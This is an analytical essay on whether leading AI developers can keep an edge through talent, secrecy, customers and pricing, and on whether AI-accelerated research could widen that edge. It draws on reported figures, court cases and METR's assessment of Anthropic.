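Skill in choosing tasks may be harder to buy than the tasks themselves. Huxiu reports that developers have become stricter, training models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklisting suppliers with messy data. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems from the programming test SWE-bench Verified, found serious faults in 59.4% of them and stopped using the test.

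Licensed text therefore gives one large developer hardly any advantage over another. An advantage in purchased tasks probably lasts six months to a year, which matches Huxiu's estimate of how far China's data industry trails Silicon Valley's. Feedback from a popular product could stay valuable for several years, because rivals can buy only imperfect substitutes, but it mostly helps with the work people already do in that product.

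### The price of a researcher

In June 2025, after the poor reception of Llama 4, Meta started a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the division. Sam Altman said Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years. According to The Wall Street Journal, Meta offered Andrew Tulloch of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab a package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch declined at first but joined in October.

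Rivals raised pay to keep their people. The Wall Street Journal calculated that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025.

Such offers can make sense for a company with enough compute. A package of $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, so a researcher would cover that annual cost by making the compute 0.13% more productive. At a start-up with $500 million of compute, the researcher would have to make it 12.5% more productive. The companies with the most compute can therefore outbid everyone else for talent, and a shortage of compute can drive researchers away. Analysts at SemiAnalysis thought that top researchers left DeepMind because Google had rented out so many of its processors under contracts that did not let it take them back.

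### What Meta got for its money

Meta released the new division's first model in April 2026, about nine months after founding the division. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes it as a reasoning model that can use tools and coordinate several agents. The model came close to the frontier. By September, Meta was claiming to have caught up, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) supports much of that claim, since Muse Spark 1.3 ranked behind only two Claude models on Artificial Analysis's index. That version was available only to Meta's partners at the time.

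Later models kept Meta near the front. In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the index, two points below Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, 2026). That month, Lambert judged that Meta had also released the strongest American open-weight model "by quite some margin" (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026). In November, Meta's small model Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost per task (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

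Meta's recovery suggests that a rich company can buy its way back into the leading group in about a year. The new researchers may not have caused the recovery, since Meta was also spending vast sums on data centres and had plenty of room to improve. But Meta also had ample compute when it made Llama 4, so compute alone cannot explain the recovery.

Meta could not keep everyone it hired. Andrew Tulloch is leaving after about 11 months, having waited for the launch of the new Muse models and assistant, according to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. Luke Metz moved more often, leaving OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returning to OpenAI in early 2026 and joining Meta that August (Fried (2026), *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes Metz as a co-founder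 of Thinking Machines, so Meta has hired at least two of that company's founders.

### Who stays and who starts a rival

The venture capital firm SignalFire measured how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Its figures come from early 2025, before Meta's big offers. The last column converts them into the share who would leave each year if the rate were constant:

| Developer | Still there after two years | Leaving each year |
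|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Low turnover may have helped Anthropic keep its know-how, though people also like to stay at a company that is doing well.

Anthropic is the best example of what departing staff can do. A group of OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. They needed billions of dollars from investors, about two years to build a competitive product, and more than five to overtake OpenAI.

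Most founders have not got that far. Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind, and Reflection AI's came from DeepMind. Lambert writes that without Meta's new model and Reflection's first one, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. So experience at a leading developer does not guarantee a frontier model. An advantage in talent probably lasts about a year against a rival with enormous resources, and much longer against one that can offer neither the same pay nor the same processors.

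### What leaks and what does not

心怡 argues that the AI industry has almost no secrets, because the basic designs come from published papers, and technical reports describe training in growing detail. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also said that keeping a disruptive technology closed protects its owner only briefly. The spread of reasoning models supports both claims, since it was rapid even though OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons.

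Papers spread general ideas. Departing employees can also explain which ideas failed, so a rival doesn't have to try them. Even without taking any files, a researcher can remember roughly how a company mixed its data or why a large training run became unstable. A model's outputs reveal its abilities and style, and a rival can train its own model on them, a method called distillation. Information can also leak through suppliers. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor, after which Meta suspended its work with the company.

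A researcher who moves to a rival cannot memorise trillions of parameters, millions of lines of code or the results of thousands of experiments, so the rival would have to steal the files. One person would also struggle to bring along a working system that hundreds of engineers maintain. The new employer may use different chips and software, so a method that depends on the old setup may need months of adjustment.

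Turnover makes it hard to keep any widely known method secret, because one person who leaves can pass it to a rival. If 30 people understand a method and leave independently at the rates in the SignalFire data, the chance that at least one leaves within six months is 81% at Anthropic and 95% at OpenAI. These figures overstate the risk of a leak, since many who leave will keep quiet or not join a competitor.

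### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides the strongest evidence that a developer values its secrets. According to Mowshowitz, the company gave METR data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each area, along with internal models' scores, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the key evidence, including the analysis of what might slow its research. METR wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

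METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether a conclusion depended on redacted evidence. One main conclusion was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which was the headline finding in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic seems to have removed much less earlier in the year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages missing from the public version of a February risk report, though that was a different kind of document.

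The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic fears speeding up its rivals, since it accepted criticism for them. They are weaker evidence that rivals would gain much from the hidden material, because a cautious company will hide anything that might help. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions and wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

Developers may have motives for secrecy besides competition. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had already crossed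 its own early-warning threshold. Publishing the exact speed-up would do little to help a rival achieve it, but it could make regulators and the public more worried.

Some secrets also lose their value quickly. A month after METR's report, Anthropic published its pretraining losses and the amount of compute used for most of its 2026 models. Outsiders can't tell whether METR's redacted material included the same figures.

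### Trade secrets in court

Copyright and patents protect little of what makes a model good, so companies have turned to trade-secret law, as lawyers explain in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a company there has to show that someone took or used a particular secret.

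It is difficult to prove that a rival obtained trade secrets by hiring a company's staff. In September 2025 xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets, including source code for the chatbot Grok, by hiring xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case for good in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take secrets, or that he had disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him (The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026)).

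Apple's case against OpenAI is still open and concerns consumer hardware, not AI models. Apple sued in July 2026 and later said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI denied the original claims and countersued in November, accusing Apple of taking OpenAI's secrets and trying to intimidate people who might leave. OpenAI said that 400 people had moved to it from Apple (The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026)). Apple says a court has ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information (Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026)). If so, a lawsuit can restrict a competitor even before a final judgment.

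Prosecutors have had more success when someone copied files. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had copied them in 2022 and 2023, so the conviction came too late to protect a lead that lasts months.

Google has also used contracts to delay the spread of knowledge. Business Insider reported in 2025 that noncompete agreements barred some DeepMind staff in Britain, where courts may enforce them, from working for a competitor for six months, or a year in senior roles. Google presumably thinks much of what they know is no longer worth protecting after that. A general idea probably gives its discoverer a lead of only a few months, and a detailed training method perhaps a year. Model weights and internal records can stay secret as long as nobody steals them, but the weights lose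 most of their commercial value once rivals have better models.

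## Do customers and distribution give a lasting advantage?

Rivals learn most methods within months, so a developer's advantage may depend more on keeping its customers than on keeping its secrets. ChatGPT has been the most popular chatbot since 2022, even in periods when rivals had better models. Businesses have been quicker than consumers to move their spending to other developers.

### The commodity argument

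Suppose two developers sell models that customers can't tell apart, and generating a million tokens costs each of them $1. If one charges $2, the other can charge $1.90 and take all the sales. The first then drops to $1.80, and so on until the price is close to $1. At that price neither earns more than a little towards the cost of training.

If customers do see a difference, a developer can charge more. For a company that sets its price to earn the most profit, the standard rule is:

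(price − cost) / price = 1 / ε

Here ε is the percentage of sales the company would lose if it raised its price by 1%. If ε is 20, as it might be for something close to a commodity, the margin is 5%. Gross margins of 65% to 85%, the range analysts give for Anthropic, imply that ε is only about 1.2 to 1.5.

The rule assumes that the company can serve everyone who wants to buy. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sometimes wanted more computing capacity than cloud companies would supply. In a shortage, even a commodity can sell for well above its cost. But open-weight models run on similar chips, and their average price kept falling in 2026, so a shortage probably doesn't explain the whole margin.

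Prices can fall sharply when a rival catches up. According to 心怡, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's o3 at a quarter of the price in June 2025, and OpenAI cut o3's price by 80%. DeepSeek started a price war in China in May 2024 by charging 1% of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. Within about two weeks, Alibaba had cut its prices by up to 97% and Baidu had made its main models free. The large companies could treat the losses as a way to attract cloud customers, but start-ups could not, because serving a model cost them more than the large companies were charging.

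### Falling prices and rising bills

Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed capability falls vary a lot. Nicolas cites the figures for GPT-3 and one of Epoch AI's estimates, and Mozilla gives the figure for GPT-4:

| What buyers get | Total fall in price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's level, 2021 to 2024 | $60 to $0.06 per million tokens | 10-fold |
| GPT-4's level, over 45 months | About 60-fold | About 3-fold |
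| Fixed capability, Epoch AI (2025) | | About 13-fold |
| Fixed benchmark score, Epoch AI | | 5- to 10-fold |

The rate depends on the capability and the period, and figures based on benchmarks may overstate the fall.

A customer who wanted only what GPT-4 could do in 2023 would now pay very little. But most customers buy newer models and use them more. Nicolas's figures for OpenRouter, the marketplace for model output, show both the fall in prices and the shift towards open models:

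| | January 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, per million tokens | $1.21 | $0.52 |
| Open models, per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.084 |
| Open models' share of paid tokens | 32% | 70% |
| Closed models' share of spending | about 90% | 72% |

The 90% follows from the other January figures. The average price of a token fell by about 76%, so total spending could rise only if customers used more than four times as many tokens. Agents can easily increase use that much, because they may read hundreds of files and try several approaches to finish one job. Tokens on OpenRouter rose by 37% in October alone. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that the average company's spending on language models rose from about $4.5 million to $7 million over two years.

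Nicolas emphasises the ratio of closed to open prices, which rose because open models' prices fell faster than closed models'. In dollars, the premium for closed models more than halved, from $0.93 to $0.44 per million tokens, and their share of spending shrank. Closed developers could still charge more, but the evidence that their pricing power grew is weaker than it appears from the ratio alone.

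Some developers raised their list prices. In February 2026 Z.ai charged 67% to 100% more for its new model GLM-5, and in July Moonshot priced Kimi K3 the same as Claude Sonnet, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices 2.3- to 4.6-fold. 心怡 compares this to commodity markets, where high-cost companies leave and the survivors raise prices enough to earn a small profit. Better models and a shortage of chips could also explain the increases.

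### How readily do customers switch?

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used OpenRouter's records to study what happened when developers released new models. New models gained users quickly, and their usage settled within weeks. Some releases mostly took customers from competing models, while others mostly attracted new customers. Many apps used several models at once, which economists call multi-homing.

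Fradkin concluded that models differ in overall quality and in what they do well, so developers can keep some pricing power. If models were interchangeable, a new one could win customers only by being cheaper, and it would take them from every rival. OpenRouter's customers chose a service that lets them change models by editing a line of code. If even they don't treat models as interchangeable, companies with more complicated systems probably don't either.

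*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that price alone explained little about which models people used. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That comparison understates the effect of a price cut, because more expensive models tend to be better. The study predicts that price will matter more as models become more alike.

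Large companies rarely leave a supplier altogether. In survey results that *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites, only 11% of company teams had changed developers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from one they already used. Yet the developers' shares of company spending on language models changed greatly:

| Developer | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
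| Google | 7% | 21% |

These shares match those published by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's customers may have stayed loyal even though its share fell, since the market was growing so fast. A developer can keep nearly all its customers and still lose its lead if new spending goes to other developers. For example, if companies spent $100 on models in one year and $300 two years later, OpenAI's share could fall from 50% to 27% while its sales rose from $50 to $81.

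Companies that use several models can also divide the work between them. A program called a router sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Another method, a cascade, tries the cheap model first and uses a more expensive one only if the answer seems poor. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* cites an experiment in which cascades matched the best model at up to 98% lower cost. Savings that large are unlikely on difficult work, but routing lets a customer cut its spending with a developer without ending the contract.

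### Habit, defaults and memory

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers in November 2026, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026). Anthropic's lead on benchmarks has not given it a comparable audience. Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott said in June that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform" (MediaPost, *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*).

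Even so, ChatGPT's share of the consumer market has fallen quickly. The web-traffic firm Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 87% of visits to chatbot websites in January 2025 and about 65% a year later, while Gemini's share rose from about 6% to more than 20%. ChatGPT kept gaining users during that year, so most of the change probably came from people trying Gemini as well or choosing it as their first chatbot. These figures leave out phone apps and AI answers in search engines.

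A large audience is also expensive when most of it doesn't pay. Consumers provide half of OpenAI's revenue, about $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly $1.40 a month per weekly user. 心怡 cites a report in The Information that the cost of serving free users helped push OpenAI's gross margin down from 40% to 33% in 2025.

Google can promote Gemini through Android, Chrome and its search engine. Default placement has been so valuable in search that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the standard search engine in Apple's browser. An American court has since barred Google from making exclusive deals for Gemini, though Google can still pay for placement. In January 2026 Apple chose Gemini as the basis for a new version of its assistant, Siri, which could already pass questions to ChatGPT. Siri's users are still Apple's customers, and Apple could later replace Gemini with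 another model.

Microsoft's experience shows that placing a product in front of people may not be enough to sell it. In January 2026 Microsoft had 15 million paid seats for Copilot, the assistant in its office software, equal to about 3% of the more than 450 million business seats for that software. The number is low partly because Copilot costs extra. Copilot originally relied on OpenAI's models, but in September 2025 Microsoft began offering Claude in it too. So the advantage of default placement belongs mainly to whoever owns the phone or the office software. Google is the only leading developer that owns both a widely used phone system and a frontier model.

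Stored memory could make chatbots harder to leave, because users have to explain less to a chatbot that already has details of their job, family and past projects. But users can ask the old chatbot to write out what it has stored and paste the result into a new one, and Anthropic has made a feature for this. The summary will miss some details, so users still lose something by switching, although probably not much if they use chatbots mainly to look things up.

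### Contracts, integration and coding tools

Business software has often been hard to replace because employees learn it and other systems depend on it. 心怡 argues that the same is true of AI, because once a company has built its work around a model, the savings from a cheaper one may not cover the cost of rebuilding. Werdmuller (2026) disagrees in *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*. He thinks a programmer can usually switch models and keep the same prompt, and that any lock-in comes from contracts and connections to a company's other systems.

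How hard it is to switch models depends on the job. A program that summarises emails needs little more than a quick test with the new model. An agent that handles insurance claims may rely on hundreds of instructions, along with access permissions and safety checks that someone has to test again.

Frequent changes of leader can also discourage switching. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a model, a rival offers the same quality for 30% less, and moving would cost $200,000. The company would recover that cost in eight months. But if its current supplier is likely to match the offer within four months, the company would probably lose at least $100,000 by moving, and might do better to stay and ask for a discount.

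Contracts give Anthropic little protection so far. Usage-based fees made up about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to companies that commit to minimum spending over several years. At the end of June, customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than the $11.6 billion that Anthropic earned in the second quarter.

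Anthropic has also depended on a few large buyers. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion. The filing did not name them, but The Information reported that some investors suspected the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, both of which also offered rivals' models. If they were right, a change in either tool's default model could have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue, even if the tool's users were happy with Claude. That dependence has probably fallen since, because a customer would have had to spend about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to provide 12% of that quarter's revenue.

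A developer can reduce this risk by selling its own coding tool. Anthropic's Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months of opening to the public. Owning the tool lets Anthropic deal with programmers directly and choose which model the tool uses. Programmers can still switch fairly easily, because their code stays in ordinary files that a competing tool can read.

### What the accounts show

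Anthropic's 2026 filings for its public offering give detailed accounts. OpenAI has put off a listing until 2027, so its figures come from executives and press reports. The amounts for OpenAI's earlier quarters below are estimates from its reported growth rates:

| Revenue | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| OpenAI | about $3.5 billion | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion |

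In one year, Anthropic's revenue went from less than half of OpenAI's to 1.7 times as much. The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the cloud company's share.

This accounting also affects the margin. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had sales of $16.3 billion and a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion, for a gross margin of 85%. It spent another $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships. Counting all of that spending as cost of revenue would reduce the margin to 66%, and adding the compute for free users would reduce it further.

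Despite these high margins, Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters to lower prices on new models and contractual discounts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned, which suggests that customers had some bargaining power but were not forcing prices down towards cost. The figure may understate the pressure, because a developer can also compete by offering a better model at the old price.

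Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives the net revenue retention in Anthropic's filing as about 900%. For every $100 that a group of customers paid a year earlier, the same group now pays about $900, counting those who left as paying nothing. Total revenue grew about 12-fold over the year, so existing customers probably provided most of the growth. But retention is an imperfect measure of loyalty, because a company that spent nine times as much on Claude might have increased its spending on OpenAI's models even more.

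The third quarter is a better test, because Anthropic's models seemed to lose ground. Mowshowitz writes that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though he also mentions claims that demand is weaker in the summer. OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to nearly 50%, and its business sales doubled. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's growth to competitive new models, AI agents and aggressive price cuts.

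New spending therefore seems to follow changes in quality and price within about a quarter. Existing customers move more slowly, since Anthropic still added $5.4 billion in quarterly revenue, more than OpenAI did. OpenAI's surge was also brief. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Higher sales had not made the company profitable either. Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) quotes The Wall Street Journal as saying that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

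### Who will earn the profits?

People who see models as commodities expect the profits to go to whoever controls access to customers. 心怡 compares AI to the oil industry, where pipelines and petrol stations earn more than drilling. On this view, OpenAI's audience and Anthropic's coding tool are worth more than the models behind them. But a good model can still win distribution, at least in a new market. Anthropic gained its business customers largely by having better models, without an existing audience like Google's or Microsoft's.

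Lorica (2026) argues in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win* that open models only need to be good enough. The software company Vercel runs a service that connects apps to many developers' models, and open models' share of tokens on it rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. He also cites a comparison in which an open model nearly matched two of Anthropic's at about a fifth of the cost per completed task. If a company moved 80% of its work from a closed model to one that cheap, its bill would fall by 64%. The closed model's developer would lose 80% of its sales to that company unless the company found more hard work for the closed model.

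So far companies have found plenty of reasons to pay for closed models. Open models handled most of the tokens on Vercel's service but received only 14% of the estimated spending. They can also be hard to run. In Mozilla's survey of developers, the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower with open models than with closed ones, and people who gave up on open models mostly blamed operational problems, not cost. Lorica, who admits a bias towards open source, concedes that the market might end up like smartphones, with open models as Android and closed ones as the more profitable iPhone.

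Nicolas attributes the high margins to a lead that developers keep renewing, which he thinks makes a moat unnecessary. By his figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together took 86% of corporate spending on AI, up from 67% a year earlier. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Some customers may have upgraded out of convenience, since it is easier to accept a supplier's new model than to test everyone else's. But Anthropic probably could not have kept its prices so far above cost for long by selling only its old models, because much cheaper models could do the same work.

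This explanation fits business customers better than the commodity view does, and the third quarter shows how little time a developer has to respond when its lead narrows. It fits consumers badly, because most people who use ChatGPT for recipes or homework have no reason to follow the rankings. OpenAI has kept the largest audience for four years, even as the leaders in those rankings changed. That audience is probably the most durable advantage any of these companies has, but it is less profitable than its size suggests.

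## Would a slowdown erode the leaders' advantage, and could automated research widen it?

Businesses pay extra for the leading closed models mainly because their developers keep improving them. If progress slowed, poorer rivals might catch up. But the leaders also use their best models to do research, and if this helps them more than it helps their rivals, their lead could grow.

### The case for cheap models

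Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argued that a developer with a small, fixed budget will eventually come close to the best models in the world, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. The three MIT researchers call a model trained on such a budget "meek". They start from a scaling law like the one in DeepMind's Chinchilla work, written in terms of effective compute C:

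L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^−0.155

The part of the loss above the 1.7 floor is the excess loss.

Gundlach and colleagues then assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, and that better methods make each operation 2.8 times as useful. Every developer benefits equally from both trends. A follower who spends $1,000 on each new model therefore has 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. The leader also spends 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. If both start with compute C₀, the difference between their losses after t years is:

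gap = 1070 × C₀^−0.155 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

Both terms in the brackets start at 1 and shrink towards zero, so the gap first grows and then closes. It peaks after about 3.3 years. These are some values from the formula, starting with $1,000 and 10^20 operations:

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
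| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.3 | about $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | about $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | about $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 | 7.2 years |

The last column shows how long ago the leader had the follower's present effective compute. The follower falls further behind in years even while its loss approaches the leader's, because the leader's extra spending reduces its own loss by less and less. Real followers are only months behind, largely because they have increased their budgets too.

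In this model, a slowdown in spending makes little difference. If the leader's budget stopped growing after five years, the gap in year 10 would be 0.06 instead of 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they modelled a halt.

People who only want to use a model should catch up even sooner. The researchers estimate that the size of model a user can run at a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year. When they compared the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best at any price, scores on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro had converged. But MMLU-Pro has a maximum score, so some convergence was inevitable. A comparison by model size was inconclusive, with the gap either constant or perhaps widening.

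### Where the argument can fail

The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the smaller exponent from the 2020 law, the gap would take nine or ten years to peak, and the follower could be at a serious disadvantage for decades.

A small gap in loss can also matter more than it seems. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5% risk of error, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is 0.20 and about 80, still only a short paragraph, when it is 0.034. The few tokens on which the models differ may also be the ones that require arithmetic or specialist knowledge.

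The argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what a model learns, so a leader can train its models for new skills after they have learned most of what they can from human text. The researchers say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds in that case.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same team, shows that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures ability. It proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (C), more slowly than log(log C).

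The length of task that a model can complete has no such limit. Suppose a follower's model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and the leader's in 0.5%, and any mistake ruins the task. The follower's model can complete a 69-step task half the time, and the leader's can complete a 138-step task half the time. If the error rates later fall to 0.1% for the follower and 0.02% for the leader, the gap in single-step success shrinks from 0.5 percentage points to 0.08. But the task lengths rise to 693 and 3,465 steps, so the leader's advantage in task length grows from twofold to fivefold.

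These numbers are invented, but real customers differ in the same way. A programmer who gives an agent short jobs and checks each one will eventually see no reason to pay for the best model. Fogelson and colleagues compare this kind of use to chess, where a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A programmer who wants to delegate a month of work at a time, however, may always have a reason to pay for the best model.

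A model that is only slightly better than the runner-up can also win a whole contract, if the customer gives all the work to the best model. And if leaders keep their methods secret, followers improve more slowly than the original argument assumes. Fogelson and colleagues point out that secrecy delays convergence on a test with a maximum score but doesn't prevent it, as long as some improvements continue to spread.

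### Rising fixed costs

Even if cheap models come close to the best ones, the frontier may have room for only a few developers. The economist John Sutton gave a reason in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). If entry costs a fixed amount, a larger market has room for more firms. But in some industries, a firm can attract customers by spending more on advertising or research. A larger market makes that spending more worthwhile, so the cost of competing grows with the market and the number of firms stays small. Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries.

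For example, suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and 60% of this is left after the cost of serving them. If staying at the frontier costs each developer $5 billion a year and they share the market equally, 12 developers can break even. If sales grow tenfold and the cost of staying at the frontier doesn't change, 120 can break even. But if competition raises that cost tenfold as well, the number is still 12.

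Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra (2025) applied similar economics to AI in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They described fierce competition among the leading developers, but warned that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market later. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, and one general model can serve many industries.

Sutton's theory explains why a market might have few firms, but not which firms, so it is compatible with first place changing often within the leading group.

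The effect also depends on customers being willing to pay for the improvements that extra spending brings. In a technical plateau, developers would have less reason to keep raising their spending, and the cost of matching the best model would fall as methods spread. More companies could then enter, but they might not, because once several companies sold equally good models, prices could fall too low to repay even a modest training cost. A plateau would therefore probably erode the leaders' technical advantage before it increased the number of developers.

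### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence that a lead could help sustain itself comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026 and interviewed about 15 staff.

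The finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled covers only well-specified tasks, and its baseline is the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Much of the public evidence comes from the AECI, the company's capability index:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
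| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would exaggerate the company's speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could explain the speed-up as a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased models make that explanation less likely.

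METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. So if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors influenced the first part of the speed-up, in late 2025. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking these judgements.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

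### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

If METR is right, code per engineer has increased far more than the pace of progress. Code is a poor measure of research, since an agent can write a great deal that nobody needs. Faster coding also doesn't remove the need for other work, and Anthropic says that people's ability to review code has become a bottleneck. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

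In September, Anthropic proposed a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. By August, AI led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. AI did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

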